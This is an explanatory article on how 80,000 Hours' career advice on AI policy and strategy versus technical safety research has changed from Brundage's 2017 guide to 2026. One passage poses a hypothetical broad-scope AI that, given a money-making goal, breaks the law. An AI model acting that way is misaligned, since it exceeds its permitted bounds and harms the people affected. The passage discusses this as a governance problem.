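# 80,000 Hours' career advice on AI policy and strategy versus technical safety research

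## What did Brundage's 2017 guide advise, and why did 80,000 Hours publish it?

80,000 Hours, named for the rough number of hours in a working life, is a nonprofit that advises people on how to do good with their careers. Ben Todd and William MacAskill founded it in July 2011. According to the entry *80,000 Hours* on the Effective Altruism Forum, the organisation at first strongly emphasised "earning to give", or taking a well-paid job in order to donate. Since about 2015 it has favoured direct work on problems, especially through research, advocacy and policy.

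80,000 Hours begins its advice by comparing problems. In *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, it splits the good one extra worker can do into three factors. Scale is how much better the world would be without the problem. Neglectedness is how few people or dollars already go towards it. Solvability is the share of the problem that doubling those resources would solve. This definition of solvability dates from 80,000 Hours' *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* (2017), published four months before the guide. Neglectedness matters because the first people to work on a problem take the best opportunities, so later ones usually achieve less.

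For careers, 80,000 Hours also considers the key bottleneck and personal fit. The key bottleneck is whatever most limits progress on a problem, often a shortage of people with a particular skill. Personal fit is how well someone is likely to do in a given job. Fit can outweigh the other factors, because 80,000 Hours thinks the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times the impact of the median performer.

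Risks from advanced AI did well on this test. In *How and why to use your career to make artificial intelligence safer* (2016), 80,000 Hours estimated that work on them received well under $10 million a year in total. That work is divided into technical safety research, which is the science and engineering of making AI systems behave as intended and avoid catastrophic harm, and AI policy and strategy, which deals with the decisions people make about those systems. In *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, written for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Dewey (2017) made much the same distinction between misalignment risks, which depend on whether AI systems will reliably do what people want, and strategic risks, which depend on how influential actors will react to the systems' arrival.

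80,000 Hours first gave advice on technical safety research. Its annual review recalled that in 2015 it considered technical safety researchers one of the most pressing talent gaps in its community, so it wrote a career review (an article assessing a single career path) for people who might fill it (80,000 Hours, 2016). The policy guide followed in June 2017 and fit that year's plan, which *80,000 Hours annual review released* (2017) describes as getting engaged readers into priority careers through one-on-one advice and articles on why and how to enter them.

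### The case for policy and strategy

Miles Brundage, who wrote the guide, was a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which had hired him the year before, according to its *FHI Annual Review 2016*. He had earlier worked on energy policy in Washington. In an interview that accompanied the guide, *Miles Brundage on the world's desperate need for AI strategists*, he told 80,000 Hours' research director, Robert Wiblin (2017), that he moved to AI because it seemed more neglected and the impact could be very large. Those are roughly the criteria 80,000 Hours itself uses.

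In the *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy* (2017), Brundage defined AI policy as "the analysis and practice of societal decision-making about AI". He chose "societal" over "governmental" because companies and other bodies also make these decisions. He used "AI strategy" to mean the big-picture questions, such as whether advanced AI should be widely distributed or held by a few, and which research problems should come first.

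Brundage's main claim was that policy and strategy work was "just as important" as technical safety research and had become relatively more neglected, since the number of people doing technical research had grown dramatically in the previous few years. Mishandling arms races, the distribution of benefits or the openness of research could lead to disaster even if researchers had solved the technical problem of controlling a machine intelligence.

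That last step shows that good policy is necessary, but not that it is as important as technical work, since a technical failure could also end in disaster under excellent policy, and Brundage put no numbers on either side. He made a better argument in the interview. He told Wiblin that safety researchers had begun to get concrete results, but fewer people had asked how to make developers act on them. A company or country in a race has a reason to skimp on safety if safety reduces performance. So the two kinds of work help each other. Safety methods that barely reduce performance make it easier for rivals to reach an agreement, because nobody gives up much by complying, and a good agreement makes it easier for developers to accept methods that reduce performance more. Brundage gave an example, stressing that he hadn't fully worked it out, in which developers might get access to the latest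 breakthroughs or computing power only if they submitted to safety monitoring.

If policy and technical work complement each other in this way, there is probably no useful general answer to which matters more. The guide's case then depends mostly on the other half of its claim, that fewer people were doing policy work.

Brundage gave three reasons for urgency:

- Solutions could take a long time to implement.
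- Some questions are easier to deal with while AI is less advanced and fewer people have fixed views or interests.
- Nobody knows when particular capabilities will arrive, and surprisingly sudden advances are possible.

The first two reasons favour policy in particular, since laws and treaties are slow to make and interests become entrenched over time. The third is equally a reason to hurry with technical research.

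The guide then divides AI policy by time horizon. Short-term policy covers issues society already faced in 2017, including liability for driverless cars, small-scale job losses, algorithmic bias and automated surveillance. Long-term policy covers issues that arise only, or to a much greater extent, once AI is far more advanced, such as geopolitical instability around human-level or superintelligent systems. Brundage thought the long-term issues were more important and less developed, and he estimated that less than 10% of AI policy work was specifically about highly capable future systems. He still saw uses for short-term work because it builds experience and credibility, some of the same policy tools may carry over, and it is more certain that the problems are real.

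The 10% figure came without a count or a method, so it's best read as an informed guess by someone who knew most of the people involved. It also depends heavily on how the field is defined. AI policy as a whole was busy and growing in 2017, but almost nobody worked on the long-term part. 80,000 Hours warns in its framework that a narrowly defined problem tends to score better than a broad one, and that a motivated person could make a problem look more or less pressing by redefining it.

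Brundage later gave up much of the distinction between short-term and long-term concerns. On the day OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 in 2019, he told 80,000 Hours in *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope* that the split was "super overblown", and that he was guilty of spreading it in an 80,000 Hours article. He now thought that both kinds of concern plausibly involved the same actors and even the same policy steps, such as building connections between AI labs or managing computing power. In his view, the sharp split rested on an overconfident assumption that AI would matter little until it suddenly mattered a great deal, while the evidence increasingly pointed to gradual change. This somewhat weakens the neglectedness argument, because if the same policy steps serve both purposes, some of the 90% were already doing relevant work without meaning to.

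### Which jobs, and for whom

Brundage sorted the jobs into four roles. Direct researchers analyse strategic considerations and propose or evaluate solutions. People working inside governments and companies negotiate what is feasible and carry it out. Advocates build support for good solutions, and recruiters guide people into the field and connect them with employers.

Brundage put research ahead of advocacy because there were few good proposals to advocate. In the interview he said the field was at the stage of high-level principles. People had a better idea than a few years earlier of what they wanted to avoid, but they had nothing "super actionable", and it wasn't clear what any individual could do to stop an arms race. He compared this to technical safety research a few years before, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom had set out the problem in his book *Superintelligence* but nobody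 yet had a concrete research agenda. The comparison suggested that AI policy would also develop an agenda, and that jobs would follow. Brundage remembered graduate students who had stayed out of technical safety about three years earlier because they doubted there would be jobs, but by 2017 leading labs were hiring.

The guide is vaguer for people drawn to practice. Brundage said it was unclear where the best place to implement long-term policy would be, and he expected it to be years before such work became especially critical. He advised these people to gain experience, aim for senior and relevant positions in a government or a major AI company, and move when political power shifts. This is in some tension with the third reason for urgency, because if sudden advances are possible, practitioners may not get those years, though having people in senior posts beforehand would partly reduce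 that risk.

Brundage was most enthusiastic about people moving from AI research into policy, which he called "a particularly exciting career trajectory". Few people in policy had a strong technical background, and he thought someone who changes how a company, a country or the whole field handles AI may in some cases have more influence than someone working on discrete technical projects. This is the closest he came to ranking policy above technical work. He added that technical skill needs to be combined with policy expertise, which the newcomer can either learn or get from a collaborator. He advised people coming from policy to learn enough to hold a casual conversation with AI researchers at a conference, and suggested reading about three AI papers a week.

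Wiblin said some people chose policy because they thought their mathematics wasn't good enough for technical research. He asked whether that was sensible, or whether strategy was actually harder because it was less precise. Brundage answered that strategy was different rather than harder or easier, and that people with different backgrounds should choose different areas. He said somebody with no technical training could still do something useful, such as by reading up on surveillance and coercion to understand what AI could do for authoritarian states.

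The guide also warns readers that they could accidentally do more harm than good. For example, someone who promotes the idea that machine intelligence confers a strategic advantage, without saying enough about cooperation, could make an arms race more likely, and someone who publishes poor or sensationalist analysis could discredit the field. Brundage advised caution and detailed discussion with experts. But he was fairly relaxed when Wiblin pressed him on this, saying that the press would run Terminator pictures whatever anyone did, and that staying out would also be a loss if you had something to contribute. He recommended building up confidence gradually and staying modest outside one's expertise.

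### What an open question looked like

Nick Beckstead, a researcher and funder at Open Philanthropy, answered questions for an appendix to the guide. (Open Philanthropy has since become Coefficient Giving, which 80,000 Hours names as its own main funder.) Asked which three questions he most wanted answered, he listed these:

- the "broad-scope deployment problem";
- a description of the most plausible or important scenarios for the development of transformative AI, with an outline of how companies, governments and researchers could realistically and beneficially respond to each;
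- the best milestones for tracking progress towards such AI, with a probability of reaching each within 5, 10 and 15 years.

Brundage explains the first in the main text. An AI system with very broad scope, capable of creative long-term reasoning, could act in ways that are hard to predict. If given the goal of making money, it might break the law, even if nobody could have foreseen this during development and testing. This raises the questions of who decides when such a system is safe to release, whether developers should agree beforehand on what counts as a risky deployment and what conditions would make one legitimate, and which of those agreements anyone could enforce. Technical work bears on all of these questions, but solving the alignment of one system would not answer them.

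A second appendix discusses whether organisations working on AI should publish their papers and source code. Such openness could speed up science and make it less likely that one actor ends up in control, but it could also help malicious users and contribute to an AI race. Brundage wanted principles for deciding what sort of openness is good and when, partly so that developers could be open today without committing to openness later, when it might be dangerous.

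Nobody had much idea how to train people for such questions, and Beckstead knew of few academics who were taking PhD students in the area. He suggested instead that smart, very interested and very self-directed people spend 50 to 500 hours (a little over a week to about three months of full-time work) on a question to see whether they could make progress. A good result would be a paper that gave a clear overview of one of the topics, or one that explained a small piece particularly well or added a new insight about it. He told people to seek plenty of advice as they worked, and to apply for a grant if money was the obstacle.

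This test of personal fit takes little time, at least at the lower end, and it involves doing the actual work. But it only tests fit for research. Beckstead thought skill at office politics was likely to be very important for practitioners and less essential for researchers, and people won't find out whether they have that skill by spending 500 hours alone on a strategy question.

### Flynn's response: few people could contribute yet

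Three months after the guide, Carrick Flynn (2017) gave a more sobering account of the job market in *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy*. Flynn had been the main recruiter at the Future of Humanity Institute for over a year and managed its AI strategy programme, but wrote in a personal capacity. Flynn argued that the field had a bottleneck, and that most people who wanted to help would have to wait for it to clear.

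The bottleneck was what Flynn called disentanglement research, which meant turning the big, entangled and badly defined questions of AI strategy into ones that ordinary researchers could study. For example, progress during the transition to advanced AI might be steady and piecemeal, as with industrial technology, or it might jump. Without a decent taxonomy of such scenarios, nobody can say in which ones a given policy would help and in which it would hurt. Flynn thought the aptitude for this work was rare and not strongly tied to other talents. He admitted that he had tried it and failed, and the only good predictor of success he knew of was having done it before.

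Everything else had to wait for it. Flynn didn't think anyone knew whether governments should tighten or loosen intellectual property law for machine learning, or whether a country should set up a national AI lab. A wrong move would be hard to reverse, since passing a law is easier than later passing its opposite. He counted only three or four recommendations to governments that seemed robust: fund safety research, commit to a principle of common good, avoid arms races, and perhaps fund joint international research projects. Brundage, commenting on a draft, agreed that detailed proposals were unlikely to hold up at that stage.

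Flynn concluded that a large majority of interested people, even extremely talented ones, would find it hard to contribute directly in the near term. He advised them to build skills, get into positions of influence (especially in the US federal government) and be ready to mobilise quickly once the direction was clear. He made exceptions for people with a record of disentanglement work, certain specialists (such as experts on Chinese politics or international relations), and experienced managers and administrators. The Future of Humanity Institute alone had four operations jobs to fill within months.

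This considerably complicates the guide's case. Brundage had argued from neglectedness, saying that because few people work on long-term policy, one more person makes a bigger difference. According to Flynn, the field was small partly because most newcomers couldn't yet do anything useful in it. The rare person who could had a stronger reason to join, because one success might create work for dozens or hundreds of others. 80,000 Hours treats diminishing returns as the norm and allows only that returns might increase at very small scales. Flynn was in effect claiming that AI strategy in 2017 was such a case.

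But people who followed Flynn's advice to hold off on concrete policy risked having little say in it, because governments were going to make AI policy with or without a finished strategy. He has since labelled the post "No longer endorsed".

### What Brundage did next

Brundage was still at the institute in April 2018, by which time he had co-written a report on malicious uses of AI, as Y Combinator's *A.I. Policy and Public Perception* (2018) notes. He joined OpenAI later that year, became its head of policy research and then its senior adviser on "AGI readiness". (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system that could do most or all of the tasks humans can.)

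In April 2024, while still there, Brundage wrote up the careers advice he was giving several times a week as *FAQs and General Advice on AI Policy Careers* (2024). In it, he said his "old career advice doc is basically obsolete", presumably meaning the 2017 guide. He blamed the pace of change, noting that Anthropic hadn't existed until a few years before and that governments had had far fewer AI policy jobs until very recently. 80,000 Hours now heads the 2017 guide with a warning that the content is likely to be out of date.

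Brundage still defined AI policy to include decisions by private as well as public actors, and he still told people to stay flexible about roles, get practical experience and work on their weak areas. But the four roles had become three "modes" of work (research, implementation and engagement), and the advice wasn't organised by the short-term/long-term split.

The bigger change was in the job market. In 2017 Brundage described a small talent pool in which someone might rise very fast. By 2024 his impression, which he called anecdotal, was that the field had too few senior researchers who could work independently and mentor others, and too many junior applicants per job. He added that the world still needed a bigger field. The shortage of experienced people had lasted beyond the early years that Flynn described, but the reason was now more ordinary, since people take time to become senior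 and the field was young.

Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024. He explained in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that he wanted more freedom to publish and more independence from the industry. He also thought that policy research, more often than safety and security work, was better done outside a company. He had changed his mind on advocacy too. He wrote that many policy ideas were still bad or too vague to judge, particularly on international competition, but that some were ready and lacked only "awareness or political will". His example was funding for the US AI Safety Institute and for the bureau that oversees exports of advanced chips. So the 2017 reason for putting research first still applied to some topics but not others, and he decided to do both research and advocacy.

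The result was the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that launched in January 2026 (Fortune, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, 2026). It works towards rigorous outside audits of the companies that build the most capable AI systems. Brundage had told Wiblin in 2017 that competitors will cut corners if they can't trust each other to follow common standards, and these audits would address that problem. In *The Launch of AVERI*, he described a small team that builds auditing tools, works with companies on pilot projects, analyses US and EU legislation, and develops its own policy proposals.

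## What do the separate career reviews tell readers to do?

By the time Brundage called his old advice obsolete, 80,000 Hours had spent years replacing it with separate reviews of the two careers. It offers fairly precise tests of who should apply for technical safety research. It has changed its description of governance careers several times, and its advice on them depends much more on a reader's citizenship, politics and willingness to never know whether the work did any good.

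### Technical safety research

In 2021, 80,000 Hours divided technical jobs between researchers, who set the direction, and engineers, who build what the research needs. Researchers usually started with a PhD in machine learning, because academic centres and DeepMind had a large share of the best positions and were likely to require one. Engineers could skip the PhD, and 80,000 Hours gave the example of Daniel Ziegler, who dropped out of one at Stanford, prepared for six weeks for an interview at OpenAI and got the job.

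80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research*, which replaced an earlier review in 2023, separates empirical from theoretical work. Empirical researchers experiment on current AI models to find dangers and ways to reduce them, which takes a lot of programming. Theoretical researchers reason about future systems, often by proving theorems about properties that a safe algorithm should have. In both, research leads propose projects and manage teams, while contributors carry out the projects. 80,000 Hours thinks that leads probably have more impact in general, but that personal fit matters more than which of the two roles someone takes.

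It gives a rough test for each:

| Role | Test of fit | Usual way in |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical contributor | Reproduce a typical machine-learning paper in a few hundred hours, or spend a few weeks adding a complex feature to a major machine-learning library or fixing a very serious bug in one | A job in software or machine-learning engineering |
| Theoretical researcher | Could have got into a top-10 PhD programme in maths or theoretical computer science | Often a PhD; few jobs, especially for contributors |
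| Research lead | Could get into a top-20 machine-learning PhD, which probably takes a first-author workshop paper and a third-author paper at a major conference | A PhD, or promotion from contributor |

The tests for empirical contributors are the most useful, because they came from employers (Google DeepMind's safety team and a hiring manager at Anthropic) and people can try them before leaving a job. But they date from 2023 or earlier, and AI tools can now do much of this coding, so passing with their help is probably weaker evidence of a candidate's ability. The tests also don't measure whether someone can choose a good research question, which a research lead needs to do.

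Passing doesn't guarantee a job either. 80,000 Hours describes a strong need for skilled researchers and engineers, but also says jobs are hard to get because the field is short of managers. A team with money but nobody free to supervise can't take on many juniors, so someone who can lead contributes more than their own research by allowing the team to hire others.

A PhD takes four to six years, which may be too long if AI advances quickly. In 2023, 80,000 Hours argued that forecasts of AI progress shouldn't much affect the decision, since fit matters more, doctoral work can be useful in itself and students can always drop out. That argument assumed transformative AI was plausible by the end of the 2030s, and it is much weaker on a shorter forecast. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, wrote that AI agents smarter than any living human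 could exist within a couple of years. On that forecast, a student who starts now would still be learning the basics when the most important work needed doing.

80,000 Hours considers the risk of doing harm the most important downside of technical safety research. People may take jobs that advance AI capabilities while they gain experience, and researchers disagree so strongly about methods that some think others' work makes catastrophe more likely. There may also be no good technical solution within reach. The pay is good, though, with 80,000 Hours citing a median of $222,000 for software engineers in the San Francisco area in 2020 and suspecting that AI roles pay more.

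### How "policy and strategy" became several careers

80,000 Hours makes its longest case for policy work in *Working in US AI policy* (2019, revised July 2023). For the original version, it spoke to three senior US officials, three other federal employees, three congressional staffers and some outside advisers and researchers. It recommended a career in US AI policy to thoughtful Americans, particularly those who could get into a top graduate school in law, policy, international relations or machine learning.

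80,000 Hours acknowledged that this was a gamble. In the revised article, it expects the median person to have little social impact. To have a large impact, someone must be in the right office at the right time with the right expertise, and the problem must be hard enough to need them but not so hard that they fail.

The case for a large impact rests partly on how much money officials control. 80,000 Hours divided the federal discretionary budget by the number of people at each level of seniority and got $425 million a year for each political appointee. It calls this more of an upper bound, since managers and their staff share control of the same funds. The figure is also miscalculated, because the $1.2 trillion budget that 80,000 Hours cites comes to $300 million for each of 4,000 appointees, and $425 million each would require about $1.7 trillion. Most of that money would go to the same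 place whoever held the job. The officials' own accounts are probably a better guide to their impact. They said they more often did good by stopping harmful policies than by starting excellent ones.

By 2021, the general review covered both halves of long-term policy and strategy, which were research to develop proposals and work to implement them. 80,000 Hours told newcomers to spend their first few years learning and meeting people, without pushing for a specific proposal. Its top recommendation for graduate study was machine learning, if the reader could get into a top-10 computer science school.

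Then the field grew. In 2023, after ChatGPT had drawn public attention to AI, 80,000 Hours reviewed "governance and coordination" instead, and listed six kinds of work:

- government work
- research on policy and strategy
- work inside AI companies
- advocacy and lobbying
- third-party auditing and evaluation
- international work and coordination

The name had changed again by March 2024, when Fenwick (2024) read the review aloud for the organisation's podcast as *AI governance and policy (Article)*. 80,000 Hours' *Topic archive* lists an update under that name in August 2024. In 2026, 80,000 Hours published separate reviews of policy research and of US government work.

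So strategy research, which Brundage had put first, became one item in a list of mostly policy practice. "Strategy" also took on a narrower meaning than in Brundage's guide. In 80,000 Hours' *AI policy and strategy research* (2026), "strategy and feasibility" means working out which policies are achievable and what coalitions could pass them. Some big questions remain, such as what international AI governance should look like, now alongside detailed ones about model testing and computing power. This is probably the right emphasis now that policymakers ask outside researchers for help with specific rules, but readers who want to work on Brundage's original questions get less guidance than before.

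### Policy research and government work

80,000 Hours considers previous research experience the most important qualification for policy research. It advises beginners to write analyses of AI policy, share them with people whose judgement they respect, and stop working alone if they get no encouragement after a month or so. Some who stop will do better with mentors, in a fellowship or a graduate programme.

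The main downside is that, according to several experts, "a lot of research on AI governance may prove to be useless". 80,000 Hours had already given that warning in 2023. The 2026 review adds reasons: results take a long time, and even when a policy passes, it's usually hard to know whether a given paper made a difference or whether the policy was good. The review opens with a successful example. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank, began studying AI export controls in 2019, when few policymakers cared, and its researchers later testified to Congress. But this is one project chosen in hindsight, so it can't show how many similar projects had no effect.

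This doesn't clearly favour technical research, because 80,000 Hours tells technical researchers that someone will probably think their work is useless whatever they do. The two paths differ more in feedback, since technical researchers can see an experiment fail within weeks, while policy researchers may never learn whether a paper succeeded.

80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* (2026) argues for practice on the grounds that carrying out ideas is often a bigger bottleneck than having them. Brundage had argued nearly the reverse in 2017, when there were few good proposals to carry out. 80,000 Hours illustrates its point with the opioid epidemic. Congress passed major laws in 2016 and 2018, but they mainly addressed prescriptions, and deaths kept rising because of illegally made fentanyl.

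The entry conditions are much more personal than in technical work:

- Most federal jobs require US citizenship and a willingness to live in Washington or spend a lot of time there. Many think tanks take non-citizens, and some congressional offices take permanent residents.
- Many jobs are partisan, and even a past donation can tie someone to one party.
- Some jobs need a security clearance, which can take many months. Current illegal drug use, including marijuana, generally rules people out.

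Relationships count as much as expertise, and 80,000 Hours says 20 to 30 informal coffee meetings aren't unusual for someone breaking into a new area. It recommends fellowships, policy or law degrees, and election campaigns as ways in. It generally advises against starting in a low-level civil service job, because promotion takes too long. The work also has long hours and high turnover. Its risk of accidental harm is higher than in most governance paths, partly because bad laws are hard to reverse, as Flynn had also warned.

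80,000 Hours is more flexible about timing in its policy advice than in its technical review. *The US AI policy landscape* (2025) tells people early in their careers to build broad career capital (skills, contacts and credentials that help in later jobs), even if that means answering phones in Congress. But it advises anyone who expects the most important AI decisions to be made within three to five years to work on AI sooner, perhaps in a congressional staff job, for which a bachelor's degree is often enough.

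### Technical governance

The two careers share much of the same work in technical governance, the use of technical expertise to design and inform AI policy. On the technical side, 80,000 Hours recommends experimental work on safety standards for AI companies, and cites METR, an independent organisation that assesses whether AI systems could be dangerous, as an example. On the governance side, it recommends research on computing power, security standards and methods for testing dangerous capabilities, as well as jobs at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that evaluates advanced models.

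The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board advertised a *Technical Governance Researcher* job, paying $120,000 to $200,000, that combined technical analysis with policy design and "stakeholder engagement". An engineer could probably do the technical analysis straight away but would have to learn the rest.

The overlap matters even for people who don't want such a job. 80,000 Hours tells technical researchers that they may be able to move into governance later, because that work often benefits from technical training and industry experience that most people lack. It tells would-be officials that technical work is often worth more than a generic policy background. It describes no comparable route from policy into technical research. This is a reason for someone who could do either to start with technical work, which keeps more options open. But coding doesn't provide contacts in Washington,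 and the 2025 guide stresses that people who wait until an issue is urgent to start building them may be too late.

### Should safety-minded people work at AI companies?

Both careers can lead to a job at a frontier AI company, which builds the most capable systems. 80,000 Hours has become more cautious about such jobs in policy. In *Working in US AI policy*, it preferred a policy job at a leading AI company to a similarly senior one in Washington, because companies had more immediate influence over AI, fewer senior people shared that influence, and moving into government later would be fairly easy. It expresses no such preference in the 2026 policy research review. Instead, it says that company jobs may offer real influence but could also help advance AI capabilities, and it tells readers to study the pros and cons before applying. In the technical review, it still names Google DeepMind,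 OpenAI and Anthropic as probably the top three companies for learning empirical research, but warns about harm.

In October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, went much further in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. He argued that safety teams aren't slowing a dangerous race enough, and that their work sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He said he had once persuaded himself that the risks were remote so that he could keep doing work he loved, and asked company researchers to consider whether they were doing the same.

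His essay followed several departures. Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic in September. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that important staff still there publicly shared the fear that companies were racing towards catastrophe. Days before the essay, David Robinson left OpenAI's safety team and called for AI labs to run like nuclear plants, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*.

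The main arguments for staying are older than Bengio's essay. Benton, who left Anthropic for METR, described former colleagues who feel trapped because less conscientious people will take their place if they stop, and they may take part in enormous harm if they continue. Bengio grants that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. Some safety work exists only inside a company. Carlsmith had spent years studying risks from advanced AI before he joined Anthropic to help design the character of its model, Claude (*Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, 2025).

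The replacement argument is strongest for ordinary engineering jobs, which a company can refill easily, but in those jobs it also implies that the person who stays makes little difference. A company would lose more if someone with rare safety skills left, but that person would also be more useful to an outside organisation. Bengio has an interest here because he founded one such organisation, the nonprofit LawZero, and the essay is partly a recruitment appeal. That doesn't make him wrong, and LawZero's funding (more than $200 million from Canada and Germany that month) suggests there will be jobs for some of the people who leave.

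Benton's position is perhaps more useful to someone choosing a first job. He thinks the public won't support restraint while it can't see what happens inside the companies, so he wants independent assessments and stricter reporting of incidents. That work needs technical people outside the companies and people inside who will cooperate with them.

Following Bengio's advice would rule out many of the best places to train in technical research. It would limit governance careers less, because most employers on 80,000 Hours' governance lists are think tanks, nonprofits and government bodies.

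### A software engineer with a US passport

80,000 Hours says a strong software engineer who is a US citizen and has no background in machine learning or policy could apply for empirical contributor jobs "right now". They don't need a PhD, and could still be promoted to research lead. Theoretical work is unlikely to work out without very strong maths. The quickest way to test their fit is to spend a few weeks on a hard feature or bug in a machine-learning library. Reproducing a paper takes 300 hours, or about five months at 15 hours a week.

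For governance work, the person's citizenship makes them eligible for most federal jobs, and their engineering experience gives them some credibility on technology. But they lack research experience, which matters most in policy research, and contacts, which matter a lot in government. 80,000 Hours would advise them to assess honestly their drug history, past donations and willingness to live in Washington, then arrange coffee meetings and apply for fellowships. They could find out whether they like policy research by writing about AI policy in their spare time for a month.

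Trying the technical test first makes sense because it takes little time, employers suggested it, and the experience would also count in a policy application. If the engineer passes but finds Bengio's argument persuasive, they could apply to METR or the Center for AI Standards and Innovation before the AI companies. Their coding skills and probably their citizenship would be useful at the Center. An engineer who already knows they would rather brief a senator's staff than debug a training run should start with the fellowships.

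## How did the order of the two careers and the ranking of problems change?

Of the two careers, 80,000 Hours put AI policy first in 2018, technical safety research first in 2022, and policy first again in 2024, this time under the name of governance. By June 2026, its list of top careers was unnumbered.

| Date | Order | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| August 2018 | AI policy and strategy, then technical safety research | None in the announcement |
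| March 2022 | Technical safety research, then AI policy | Higher demand for safety engineers |
| August 2024 | AI governance and policy, then technical safety research | More jobs and readier governments, a less developed field, industry lobbying, risks besides misalignment, and the need to buy time for technical work and get it applied |
| June 2026 | No order, but technical governance has a "key bottleneck" tag and technical safety research doesn't | None on the list; the career review cites a shortage of technical people in policy |

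### Policy first in 2018, technical research first in 2022

In 2017, before 80,000 Hours put policy first, Wiblin listed technical research ahead of strategy and policy research in a profile of AI as a global problem. He wrote that the problem would ultimately require a technical solution. Money was plentiful, but researchers were scarce. He also saw a real need for people in strategy, but called it an especially difficult area because it was easy to do more harm than good. Brundage's guide, published the same year, called the two kinds of work equally important.

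Todd published the list of ten "priority paths" on 12 August 2018, according to a bibliography on the EA Forum. AI policy and strategy came first and technical safety research second, followed by grantmaking and jobs at effective altruist organisations. 80,000 Hours gave no reason in its announcement for putting policy above technical research, and it didn't say explicitly that the paths were in order of impact. But when the order next changed, Todd wrote of moving technical research "ahead of AI policy", which suggests that they were.

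He announced that change in a thread, *Which career paths are highest-impact?* (Todd, 2022). *Benjamin Todd*, his profile on the recommendation-sharing site upcarta, lists the thread under 25 March 2022, and *EA organization updates March 2022* (2022) also mentions the new list. Todd's reason was that demand for technical safety engineers seemed to have risen significantly over the previous few years. He didn't say that policy work had become less valuable.

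The rest of the update also aimed to fill whatever gap was largest at the time. Because funding had grown, Todd thought the main shortage was now of people to found projects, so 80,000 Hours added a profile on founding organisations and moved earning to give down to "sometimes recommended". It put operations management back on the list because new organisations were trying to grow fast.

According to Todd, 80,000 Hours looks for careers that would relieve the key bottlenecks in its top problems and that at least 30 people could pursue. It then ranks them "assuming constant personal fit", that is, as if each person would be equally good at all of them. He warned that the ranking was "sketchy and usually dominated by your fit!"

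80,000 Hours surveys domain experts and advisers who share its values, according to its account of its research process quoted in *Should 80,000 Hours be more transparent about how they rank*. For its lists of top problems and careers, it assigns one person to gather views from inside and outside the organisation and settle its position without a formula. That seems a reasonable way to form a judgement, but it means a swap between first and second place could reflect a fairly small change in opinion.

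A reader of Todd's newsletter asked how he would answer the complaint that 80,000 Hours often changes career-altering recommendations. He replied that the best opportunities will change over time, so the list is meant to change. This is a good answer for someone choosing their next job, but less comforting for someone who started a PhD in machine learning because technical research was at the top in March 2022. The order changed again less than two and a half years later, well before they could have finished.

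### Why governance went back to the top in 2024

In late August 2024, 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our research about AI risk and careers* announced that governance and technical research had swapped places in the organization's ranking of careers, and gave nine reasons for the change.

80,000 Hours saw a particularly large increase in governance roles, and governments seemed readier to act than they had a few years before. It had also become clearer that people who shape policy inside the main AI organisations could have a critical influence. By 2024 there had been international summits, export controls on AI hardware, an executive order from President Biden and the EU's AI Act. Policymakers were debating specific measures, such as requiring a company to make a "safety case" (a structured argument that a model is safe enough) before deploying a model.

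80,000 Hours also reported that many experts were increasingly excited about technical governance. It knew of many people with technical talent and track records who had chosen governance because they thought they could make a bigger difference there. But governance was still the less developed field. Brundage had made a similar point in 2017, when there were far fewer jobs available.

AI companies were now clearly lobbying against policies meant to reduce risk, so 80,000 Hours thought it plausible that sensible policies needed more advocates. In 2017, Brundage had put research ahead of advocacy because there was little to advocate.

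Another reason was that AI poses dangers besides misalignment. Preventing catastrophic misuse, stable totalitarianism and the possible suffering of digital minds (AI systems that might have experiences of their own) would also require good governance. 80,000 Hours called it plausible, though highly uncertain, that these other risks make up most of the bad outcomes in worlds with transformative AI, in which case even completely solving alignment would leave most of the danger in place.

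The remaining two reasons were about helping technical work succeed, so both assumed that someone was doing promising technical research. As competition intensified, humanity might need to make strategic decisions about AI development to gain time for improving safety methods. And if researchers did make a breakthrough, getting every developer to use it consistently would probably require rules. Brundage had made a version of this argument in 2017, and 80,000 Hours now found it increasingly plausible and thought such rules increasingly feasible.

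80,000 Hours softened the announcement. It still considered technical research extremely valuable and "easily" the best option for many people who fit it well, and it noted that some work could go under either heading.

80,000 Hours moved technical research above governance in 2022 because demand for engineers had risen, and moved governance back above it in 2024, partly because governance jobs had grown in number. It didn't report a fall in demand for the other career either time.

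### A list without numbers in 2026

80,000 Hours' *Top career paths*, as it stood on 6 June 2026, has 24 careers and no ranking. Six of them carry a "key bottleneck" tag and come first:

- AI safety fieldbuilding (getting more people to work on the main AI issues)
- grantmaking
- pandemic prevention and biosecurity
- US electoral politics
- scaling organisations
- technical governance

Technical safety research has no tag, but neither do AI policy and strategy research, AI policy in the US government, congressional staffing or AI safety advocacy. The tag is therefore some evidence that 80,000 Hours sees a more acute shortage in technical governance than in technical safety research, but not that it ranks governance as a whole higher.

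A career's position on the page doesn't show how highly 80,000 Hours ranks it. The untagged careers are in alphabetical order, except that those with unfinished reviews come last. Technical safety research is near the top of that group because its name begins with "AI", while policy research is near the bottom because its new review wasn't ready. The tagged careers follow the same rule, and technical governance is last of the six only because its review wasn't ready either.

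The 80,000 Hours website menu from the same month gives a better hint of an order. It listed governance and policy first among AI-focused careers and technical safety research second, which isn't alphabetical. But a menu is a weak basis for choosing a career, and the order may be left over from 2024.

80,000 Hours explained the shortage later in June in *Technical governance*, using AI chip exports as its example. In October 2022 the US restricted exports of chips above a certain performance threshold. Within months, Nvidia was selling Chinese customers a chip with the same underlying design and one specification changed just enough to fall below the threshold. Officials had agreed on the goal, but the rule failed partly because of how they had defined a high-performance chip. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to close another loophole, which had let companies use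 controlled chips remotely through the cloud.

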